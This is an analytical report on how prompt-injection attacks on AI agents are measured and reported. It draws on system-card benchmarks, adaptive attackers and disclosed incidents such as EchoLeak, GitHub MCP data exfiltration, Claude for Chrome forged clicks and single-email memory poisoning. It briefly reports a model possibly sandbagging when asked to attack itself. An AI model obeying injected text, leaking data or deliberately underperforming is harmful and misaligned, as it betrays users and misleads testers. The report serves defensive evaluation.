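The attacked session has the full record of what the agent read and did, including, in some frameworks, its reasoning. This seems to be why its explanations are more useful. Removing the reasoning from the record lowered the success rate of later attacks by 6 to 17 percentage points. Asking the attacked session also helped more with indirect attacks (7.4 points) than with direct ones (2.9 points). An indirect attack can fail at many places in a long series of tool calls, and a summary may leave out the step where it failed.

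The same session was bad at writing the next attack, partly because refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks. But GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework refused in only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct attacks still dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging (performing below one's ability) but do not claim to know the cause.

Testers who simply asked the invoice assistant to attack itself could thus think the assistant was strong when their attacks were weak. They also need to report that they had inside access. A dishonest employee could ask the assistant why it refused a payment, although the employee might not see its reasoning. An outside supplier probably couldn't ask the assistant or see its reasoning. The 63.2% figure is therefore a better estimate of what the system's owner can find than of what a supplier could achieve.

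### Changing one variable at a time

Adaptive searches are good at finding attacks, but it is hard to work out why those attacks succeed. If the tenth forged invoice works, it may differ from the first in tone, length, position and the action it requests, so testers cannot tell which change was responsible.

In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) proposes an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, based on a study of 14 models. The primary report is an article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, published on 15 October. The publication's author page, *J.D. Salbego* (2026), identifies Salbego as the founder and CEO of ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents, and as the leader of its red team. Like several other studies in this field, the study comes from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

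*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) is a much smaller study that isolates one variable at a time. Its four experiments, all on the same 20 scenarios, separately vary the step at which the agent meets the hostile text, the model, the way the text is framed and the number of turns the agent may take. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 60% of the time when the text came at the first step and never when it came at the fourth or fifth.

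If the 60% comes from one run per scenario, its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, but the drop to zero is still too large to attribute to chance. Position may not be the only cause, though. The agent had at most five turns, so if it read the text on the fifth, it had little or no time left to act on it. The experiment with different turn limits helps separate these two explanations.

Changing one variable at a time can miss the effects of combinations. In Sakib and colleagues' results, described earlier, moving the same text from a tool's output to its description made some models much less safe and others safer. Advice based on an experiment with one model would have been wrong for another.

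Using the same attack text throughout creates another problem. A text that fails at the fourth step may just be wrong for that step, and a revised one could work there. Testers can address this by searching for new attacks in each setting, with the same budget, and comparing the best ones found. The number of runs grows quickly, since five positions, 14 models and 100 attempts for each combination come to 7,000.

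### How much searching a real attacker can do

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a defence only against fixed attacks shows very little, since real attackers will see the defence and work around it. They don't limit the attacker's computing power, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day.

People who run monitored systems can reply that no supplier gets to send a thousand forged invoices and read the assistant's reasoning after each one. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) gives them some support. Irarrázaval put a secret file on a computer run by an assistant using Claude Opus 4.6 and invited the public to extract the file's contents by email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

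The attackers got little feedback, because the assistant had instructions not to reply. Google also suspended the assistant's email account for three days over the unusual volume of messages and requests. The assistant may have been warier than one in normal use. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. Irarrázaval later had it read each email in a fresh context, because obvious attacks in a batch were making it suspicious of the other emails.

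The attackers in Jain and colleagues' study saw replies, and they succeeded against the same model in 8.3% of runs. The tasks also differed, so the gap between the two results can't all be attributed to feedback. The results are still compatible, because the attackers in the other study sent messages without seeing any replies.

A simple calculation, which makes strong assumptions, shows when monitoring helps. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker blocked for good. If attempts are independent and the attacker keeps going until one of these happens,

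P(success before being blocked) = p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p = 2% and d = 10%, monitoring reduces the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from 100% to about 17%. If the attacker first practises on a copy of the system and arrives with an invoice that works 60% of the time, the chance of eventually succeeding under the same monitoring is about 94%.

An attacker with few real attempts can still search for a working attack beforehand. Zhu and Yang assume that the attacker has one chance to place hostile content, but their testers can first refine it on a replica. Whether a thief could do the same depends on how good a copy they can get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on others, but attacks that had beaten weak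 models rarely worked on stronger ones. Practising on a weak free model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong one. Renting the model that the invoice company uses would be better, although the attacker would still have to guess the company's instructions and tools, and the model's developer might notice the practice.

Judging either side of the dispute requires knowing the attacker's budget, access and feedback as well as the success rate.

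| Test | What the attacker could see | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irarrázaval | The published challenge, but normally no replies | Over 6,000 emails in total | No leak |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | The full conversation | About 271,000 attempts in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Jain and colleagues | Each earlier reply | 15 rounds per run | 8.3% to 19.0% of runs, depending on the model |
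| Nasr and colleagues, MELON with its design known | The design of the defence and feedback on each attempt | Large computing resources | 95% of cases |

The competition's 0.5% is less reassuring than it looks beside the 95%, because it is the share of all participants' attempts that succeeded. Participants still found successful attacks against all 13 models. An attack also counted only if it was hidden from the user, which made success harder than in many other tests.

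For the invoice assistant, the testers could report how often an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, first when the attacker sees only the feedback a supplier would get and then when the attacker sees the full record of each run. They should also report a third result, for an attacker who practises on a copy and then sends three invoices to a monitored system. If the company blocks suppliers after three suspicious invoices, the rate for 100 attempts overstates what an outsider without a copy can do. If outsiders can rent the same model and guess most of the setup, the result after practice is the relevant one.

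## Tests of frontier models before release

The invoice company is unlikely to run thousands of attacks on every model it considers. It can instead read developers' pre-release test results in system cards, which are long documents about a model's abilities, weaknesses and safeguards. Each figure depends on the attacks, test environments and safeguards the developer chose, so the company has to know those choices to use the figure.

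### What developers run

Anthropic's system cards are the most detailed series. The newest, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, has a section on prompt injection, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) explain the methods at length. They cover coding, tool use, web browsing and computer use, in which the model reads a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard.

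Gray Swan, a security company, runs a shared set of attacks on models from many developers. It also supplies Shade, an automated attacker that Anthropic uses to test coding and computer use. Anthropic built its own browsing test, which uses attacks by professional red teamers. Earlier model cards also included results from a live bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

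Anthropic runs separate tests for hostile users. In September, it tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious requests to its coding agent, Claude Code, each made ten times, and on 112 harmful computer-use tasks. The model refused 90.3% of the coding requests and 85.7% of the tasks. Both sets are fixed, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a dishonest employee who keeps rewording a request. The refusals of DTap's plainly worded requests have the same limitation.

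OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models already scored too close to the maximum on common robustness tests for those tests to be informative. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in August. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so the 0.05% may partly reflect exposure to that particular attacker.

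In September, OpenAI said its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol. The company had also tested the model in realistic browsing and office settings.

### How Gray Swan chose its attacks

Anthropic used to report results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, named after a 2025 challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. In June 2026, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan had built with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several model developers.

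The attacks come from public competitions in which people try to hijack frontier models during simulated tasks. A hijacked agent might leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unauthorized payment. After a competition, Gray Swan removes duplicate attacks and keeps those that work on several of the target models. The collection grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July version to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by September.

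This selection excludes attacks that worked on only one model. As with DTap's attacks, the resulting set is harsher than a random sample, though nobody tailored it to the model under test.

Models that took part in a competition are at a disadvantage because people wrote many of the attacks specifically for them. Anthropic's July chart included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its results were not directly comparable. In September, Anthropic left such models out. It could then use attacks it had previously held back, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark.

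### The Opus 5 results

In July, a single attack from the IPI benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among models from other developers, Muse Spark had the lowest success rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0%.

Two months later, Anthropic reported higher attack success rates for Opus 5, 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% within 15. The September benchmark contained new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic ran it with classifiers that sometimes pass a request to an older model. Anthropic did not separate the effects of these changes. On the September benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts nearly five times as often against Opus 5 as against Fable 5.1, which had a rate of 1.0%. Comparing the July rate for Opus 5 with the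 September rate for Fable 5.1 would make the difference appear only twofold.

The July browser test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attack. No attempt succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which doesn't mention the safeguards. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of the ten attempts worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios. With the model's reasoning also switched off, that number rose to 15.

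The result with safeguards also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 had zero successful attacks with auto mode too, but attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios without it. The figures without safeguards, 11 and 71, are more relevant to a company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models and lacks equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic chose the browser scenarios so that the model would always see the attack. The rates therefore apply only when the agent opens the hostile page, as in the earlier tests that skip retrieval. Zero successes with auto mode on also don't rule out a small remaining risk, and a later section explains how large that risk could be.

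### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

An older result shows that attacks succeed more often when attackers get more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The figures come from ART, the benchmark Anthropic used to evaluate tool use in the model's card.

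If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

This gives about 38% for ten attempts, not far from the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred. The attacker did much worse than that, so the chance of success cannot have been the same everywhere. Suppose instead that 37% of scenarios never fall and that each attempt at the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The formula becomes

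0.63 × (1 − (1 − 0.075)ᵏ).

| Attempts | Same chance in every scenario | Two groups of scenarios | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The second version fits well, but it has two adjustable parameters and only three results to fit. A gradual spread from weak to strong scenarios might also fit. "Never" can mean only that a hundred attempts with Gray Swan's attacks did not succeed.

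The card for Opus 5 contains more direct evidence that successes cluster. In the computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. That is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one success.

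GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern on the IPI benchmark. If the attempts were independent, its 3.1% rate for one attempt would imply 38% for 15, almost twice the measured 20.0%.

The invoice company needs to know whether attacks succeed in scenarios similar to paying an invoice. An average over all scenarios doesn't show this, but a breakdown by type of task helps. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts at a rate of 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 was also most vulnerable in computer use on this benchmark. An assistant that calls a payment tool may therefore be safer from hidden instructions than one that clicks through the bank's website.

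### Shade in coding tasks

Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human testers. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against the newest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and they risk detection with each attempt. But the test is easier on the model in one respect than the tests in the previous section, because Gray Swan runs the trained attacker unchanged. The attacker has adapted to the scenarios and to older models, but not to the model being tested.

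In September, Gray Swan added a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. All the models had reasoning switched on. Probes are detectors that inspect tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
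|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The 0.56% attack success rate in its July card was only a lower bound, and within two months a better attacker raised it above 90% on the same coding scenarios. Anthropic stresses that the new rates do not represent what it expects from real attackers, but it plans to use the stronger Shade as its main coding test.

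The probes blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded only fell from 38 to 36. An attacker with 200 tries can still succeed when most of them are blocked. The probes would help much more in a product that suspended an account after a few detected attacks.

### The model, its safeguards and its fallback

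A user who selects Fable 5.1 doesn't always get an answer from Fable 5.1. Classifiers check for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the cyber classifier objects, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave these classifiers on, to protect its more capable models from misuse. As a result, the tests often measure a mixture of two models:

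ASR = s × ASR(fallback) + (1 − s) × ASR(selected model),

where s is the share of requests that the fallback model answers.

Coding tasks often trigger the cyber classifier. In the test with the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests addressed to Fable 5.1, and attacks against it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The formula gives 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%, close to the 9.26% in the table. For Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests. The first column of the table therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8 in both rows and is a poor comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.

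Sonnet 5 is a rough control because none of its requests went to another model. Its rate was 0.31% in July and 0.3% in September, so the attacker had probably not become more effective. Over the same period, the rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the September test. This fallback probably caused most of the increase.

With the stronger version of Shade, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which implies a success rate of about 89% against Opus 4.8.

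These zeros are encouraging, but they don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that the classifier diverted to the other model, which may have been the more dangerous ones. A fair comparison would run both models on the same attacks with the classifier off, which outside testers can no longer do.

Fallback also mattered in the September browser test, where 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, and roughly 17% of those succeeded, accounting for 20 of the 29 successes. Among the attempts with no fallback, about 0.9% succeeded. On the IPI benchmark, however, fallback made no visible difference. One attack succeeded in 1,653 runs answered by the fallback model, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs answered by Fable 5.1. A low success rate against the fallback model on one set of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee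 a low rate on another.

The invoice company needs separate rates for the model alone, for the model with its safeguards, and for requests that the fallback model answers:

- If the company reaches the model through its own software, it may not have the probes or auto mode, and the rate without those protections is the closest guide.
- If its employees use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, they always have the probes. The rate without safeguards then describes a configuration that Cowork doesn't offer.
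- If the company's work often triggers the classifiers, the fallback model's rate matters most. An invoice from a security firm that describes its penetration tests might be enough to do this.

Customers with access to Mythos get another combination of model and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic ran the September injection tests on Fable 5.1 because most people use that version.

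Separate rates are also useful for judging auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. For an attack to cause harm, all of its defences have to fail:

P(harm) = P(probe misses the text) × P(model obeys, given a miss) × P(classifier allows the action, given both).

Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier separately, because the probes inspect incoming data and the classifier inspects outgoing actions. Their failures could still be correlated. For example, a forged contract could get past both, because the resulting payment is an ordinary call to the payment tool. In that case, multiplying their average failure rates would make the combination look safer than it is.

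### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

Claude models do much better than their rivals on the benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company. In September, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. But the safeguards differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while it reached the other models through their public interfaces, which may include such protections. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's lead. Claude's blocking classifiers were on in September, which could overstate its lead, but they made little difference to its rates on this benchmark.

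The benchmark also does not cover the same tasks for every model. Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8, an open model from Alibaba, on computer use, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. A total that leaves out the hardest category could make a model look safer than it is.

The reasoning setting can also have a large effect on results. With the stronger Shade, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 19.47% of the time with reasoning and 40.30% without it. The IPI results are for models with extended reasoning, whereas OpenAI runs its safety tests of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, which it considers representative of most use. The setting is also easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that in earlier tests of Claude 5 models, runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it because the interface's default had changed.

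Different tests can rank one company's models in opposite orders. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Gray Swan's July test found Sol the most robust, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. In OpenAI's August results, Luna had the lowest success rate for indirect attacks and Sol the highest. However, OpenAI's rates are close together and count single attempts, and the models may have changed between the tests.

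An average can also hide a weak route within one model. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security, compared two of the robustness scores in OpenAI's June card for GPT-5.6. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors, which link the model to services such as email, but 0.910 on function calling, the general way a model calls a developer's tools. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 9% of the attacks through function calls succeeded. The invoice assistant's payment tool would probably use function calling.

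Developers also differ in whether they publish results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the testing company Promptfoo had broken GPT-5.2's safeguards in 4.3% of baseline tests and 78.5% of multi-turn tests. OpenAI's system card for that model had no equivalent figures. The tests used jailbreaks by a hostile user, not injections, but they are relevant to the invoice company because it could have dishonest employees as well as dishonest suppliers.

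Comparisons between models in one company's series are more reliable if the test has stayed the same. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. A model can therefore improve against hostile documents while getting worse against hostile users, which a single security score would not show.

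### Which channels the tests compromise

The table uses the channels from the start of the report. The Anthropic column covers the September card's agentic tests and one of its honesty tests. The OpenAI column covers the August results, with the routes TechRepublic lists. The Google column covers older work, the main scenario of Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini, described in the previous section.

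| Channel | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Google, Gemini in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Orders to state something false | Not listed | Honest |
| User message | Fixed malicious requests | Attacks by GPT-Red | Honest |
| Retrieved documents and tool outputs | Tool results, web pages and screens | Emails, web pages, files, code repositories and tool responses | A hostile email |
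| Tool metadata | No rate | Not listed | Honest |
| Skills | No rate | Not listed | Honest |
| Memory | No rate | Not listed | Honest |
| Training data | No rate | Not listed | Honest |

Where the table gives no rate for a channel, customers can't tell from these results how the model performs when that channel is compromised. The developer may have tested the channel without publishing a rate.

Results for tool outputs are a poor substitute for the missing rates on tool metadata because, as Sakib and colleagues found, a text that fails in one place can work in the other. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned metadata fill part of this gap. They included Fable 5 but did not use attacks tailored to it. Testers could give an adaptive attacker like Shade the same 200 attempts to rewrite a tool description.

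Memory needs a different kind of test, with at least two sessions. A hostile document might not affect the task in which the agent reads it but still leave a false note in memory for a later session. A program that checks only the first task for harm would record the attack as unsuccessful. Developers could publish a separate success rate for each step of the attack, as Pulipaka and colleagues did.

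Training data is the hardest channel to include, because a developer can't plant a backdoor in the model it is about to release. It would have to train a second model on poisoned data, which is very expensive at full size. A system card could still describe experiments on smaller models and tests of the data checks with harmless marked documents. Anthropic helped run the 250-document study described earlier, but that study tested a method of attack, not the safety of a particular release.

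Injection tests miss some kinds of hostile content even within the channels they cover. Anthropic defines robustness by how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction, which leaves out documents that only state something false. Of the six scenarios for the invoice assistant, only the instruction hidden in an invoice closely matches the published injection tests. The company would have to run its own tests for the forged contract, the altered tool description, the poisoned fine-tuning data and the false note in memory, or ask the developer for results not in these cards.

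## Attacks reported against deployed systems

System cards give no attack success rates for tool metadata, skills or memory, so the invoice company might look instead at attacks on products already in use. Security researchers carried out most of the published attacks, usually on their own accounts, so the results show that an attack route works but not that criminals have used it.

### EchoLeak and the GitHub server

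EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot's search could return the email together with confidential documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) notes that the victim did not have to click anything.

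Microsoft had defences at several of these steps. Aim Security got past the injection filter by wording the email as if it were addressed to the employee, and past the link filter by using a less common link format. It also routed the image request through a Microsoft service that the browser's rules permitted. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs described an attack on an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public code repository on GitHub. Invariant Labs posted one that contained instructions for an agent and then asked Claude Desktop to look through the repository's issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and copied personal details from them into a public proposal for a code change.

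The agent could do this because the user's access key covered both public and private repositories. GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server alone, because every tool worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. The invoice assistant would have a similar weakness if one login let it read every supplier's contract and write to any supplier.

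### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, Claude's website. A second, malicious extension could place a script there and use it to give Claude any command. Anthropic responded in May by restricting such commands to nine fixed tasks.

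In July, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start those tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude for Chrome waits for a click on a certain page element but does not check whether a person or a script made it. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says the researchers complained that Anthropic had limited what could be requested but not who could request it.

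By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran immediately if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. Its demonstration used six lines of code pasted into the browser's console to trigger the task, but did not show an attacker receiving the user's email.

Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying fault under an earlier report from LayerX. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found the same code. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July. The researchers proposed a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by scripts.

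Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. That label seems a poor fit, because the text Claude receives is Anthropic's own. The attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, so training a model to resist hostile text would not have helped.

*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported a demonstration that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude's browser agent and those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

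### One email that poisons a memory

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tests whether a single email can plant a false memory in a personal agent. The attacker could not see the agent's replies or try again. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not tell the user, and acted on it in a later session.

The researchers trained a small model to write the emails by having it practise on a simulated agent. They then tested it on 56 new cases using real agent software. In some runs, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, and in others the user asked it to. In a third condition, the researchers simulated a careful user, who also asked the agent to list its actions.

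| Agent | Best hand-written attack | Trained attacker, scheduled check | Trained attacker, user's request | Trained attacker, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

A tester who tried only the five hand-written attacks would have concluded that both agents were safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also looked well protected in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, where it stored at most 6.5% of the false memories. In this study, it stored 73.2% during scheduled checks. The two studies used different software and tasks, but the trained attacker probably explains much of the difference, because this study's hand-written emails planted nothing in Claude's memory.

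Asking the agent what it did is an easy precaution, but it mainly helps the user notice the attack. When the user was careful, the agent with GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, asking the user to confirm sensitive entries and keeping a log of changes.

The researchers ran the agents in isolated containers with test accounts, not live ones. Each test began with the email already in the mailbox, so the results do not show whether a spam filter would have stopped it.

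### Other attacks on browsers and coding agents

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks in about ten days of July. They involved Claude for Chrome, poisoned memory, a poisoned model described by the security company Semgrep, and connectors studied by PromptArmor. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) also counts four teams in roughly ten days, and says the entry point was always content the agent read, never code the attacker ran. This does not fit Claude for Chrome, where the attacker needs a script running in the victim's browser.

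Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, describes another July attack, on Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Text one pixel high on a web page led the agent to rewrite the file that lists its MCP servers, and the software then started the attacker's server automatically. The attack began with a compromised web page, but the agent's permission to edit its own configuration gave the attacker a tool server as well. If the software had refused to start unapproved servers, it would have stopped the attack even after the model obeyed the hidden text.

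In August, Zenity attacked Claude's browser agent with an email. When the user asked for an inbox summary, the agent sent Gmail data to the attacker and shared the user's Google Drive, according to CTech. Notebookcheck reports that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. An approval step may offer less protection than Manifold's two severity ratings suggest, though the protection depends on what the agent asks and when. Zenity also used a calendar invitation to make the Comet browser's agent read local files and steal login details. Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding that week and has a commercial interest in such findings.

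### Which tests would have found the flaws

The table compares the cases with a standard injection test such as AgentDojo.

| Case | Compromised channel | Would a standard injection test have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Retrieved email | Only if it also recorded what the browser loaded |
| GitHub server | Tool output containing a public issue | Yes, if the test account also held private data |
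| Claude for Chrome | User message, triggered by another program | No, because there was no hostile text |
| Poisoned memory | Email, then memory | Only with a second session and stronger attacks than the hand-written ones |
| Kiro | Web page, then the list of tool servers | Only if the replica included the configuration file and started the servers |
| Semgrep's poisoned model | The model itself | No, because the test assumes an honest model |

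Testers need to know more than an attack's input channel to choose the right test. EchoLeak and the GitHub attack both began with text that an outsider could send, but EchoLeak sent data out through an image rather than a tool call. A tester who checked only the model's tool calls would have recorded that EchoLeak failed. The invoice company therefore has reason to test the whole product, including how it displays replies and which outside addresses it can contact.

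Testing Claude for Chrome required the wider assumption that someone other than the user could issue the user's commands. Testers could have simulated this without writing any prompts, by running a second extension beside Claude's and checking whether it could start a task.

These judgements benefit from hindsight. A test designer working in 2024, before EchoLeak was reported, might not have thought of images. The GitHub row also assumes that the test account would have had a private repository with something worth stealing.

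### Evidence of criminal use

There is less evidence of attacks by criminals than of demonstrations. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and investment, but the tools may never work against a well-defended agent.

Businesses were already using a related method, which Microsoft named AI Recommendation Poisoning. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* describes a February report by Microsoft's security researchers on 60 days of AI-related links found in email traffic. The researchers identified more than 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries to poison assistants' memories. These attempts took place outside the laboratory, but they came from real companies, not thieves. The count covers only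 attempts, not how many assistants stored the planted text or changed their recommendations.

Attackers have also compromised tools and skills. The malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, mentioned earlier, were available for anyone to install. In September 2025, Koi Security found that an MCP server for sending email had begun to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The server's own code made the copies, so the attacker did not have to deceive a model. Comparing the emails requested with the emails sent would have revealed the copying, which a test of poisoned descriptions would have missed.

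Reports on AI and crime often combine attacks on AI systems with attacks that use them. The Tech Times article cites an 89% annual rise in AI-enabled attacks and an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls. Both involve attackers who use AI as a tool, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers hijack a company's assistant. None of the reports described here identifies a company that lost money because its assistant followed an instruction hidden in a document.

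### The survey of 100 agents

Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* surveys 100 commercial and publicly available agents, scoring each one's default configuration from public evidence. The report describes the survey as "Not a penetration test", and no agent was given a hostile document. A June 2026 Tech Times headline used a figure from the survey to claim that only 11% of AI agents "survive a single hostile document".

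An automated series of AI models collects vendors' documentation, published vulnerabilities and independent research on each agent. It then assigns the scores and checks them, and people review whatever it flags and approve the final set. Adversa AI gives three scores:

- *attack surface*, from 1 to 10, for how easily an attacker could compromise the agent
- *blast radius*, from 1 to 10, for how much damage a compromised agent could do
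- *defence controls*, from 0 to 15, which adds up to three points for each of input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring

The 11% are the "Fortified Leaders", agents that score at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defence. An agent with strong defences and a small attack surface is classed as a "Tight Operator" instead, so it would be counted as a failure under the headline.

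A system can also meet the threshold for defence and still have serious gaps. An agent with three points each for isolation and monitoring, one for limits on actions and none for filtering would reach 7, but it might not resist a forged invoice. Low scores are ambiguous too, because the survey limits the credit for defences that outsiders cannot verify. A closed product may score badly because it is weak or because its maker has published little.

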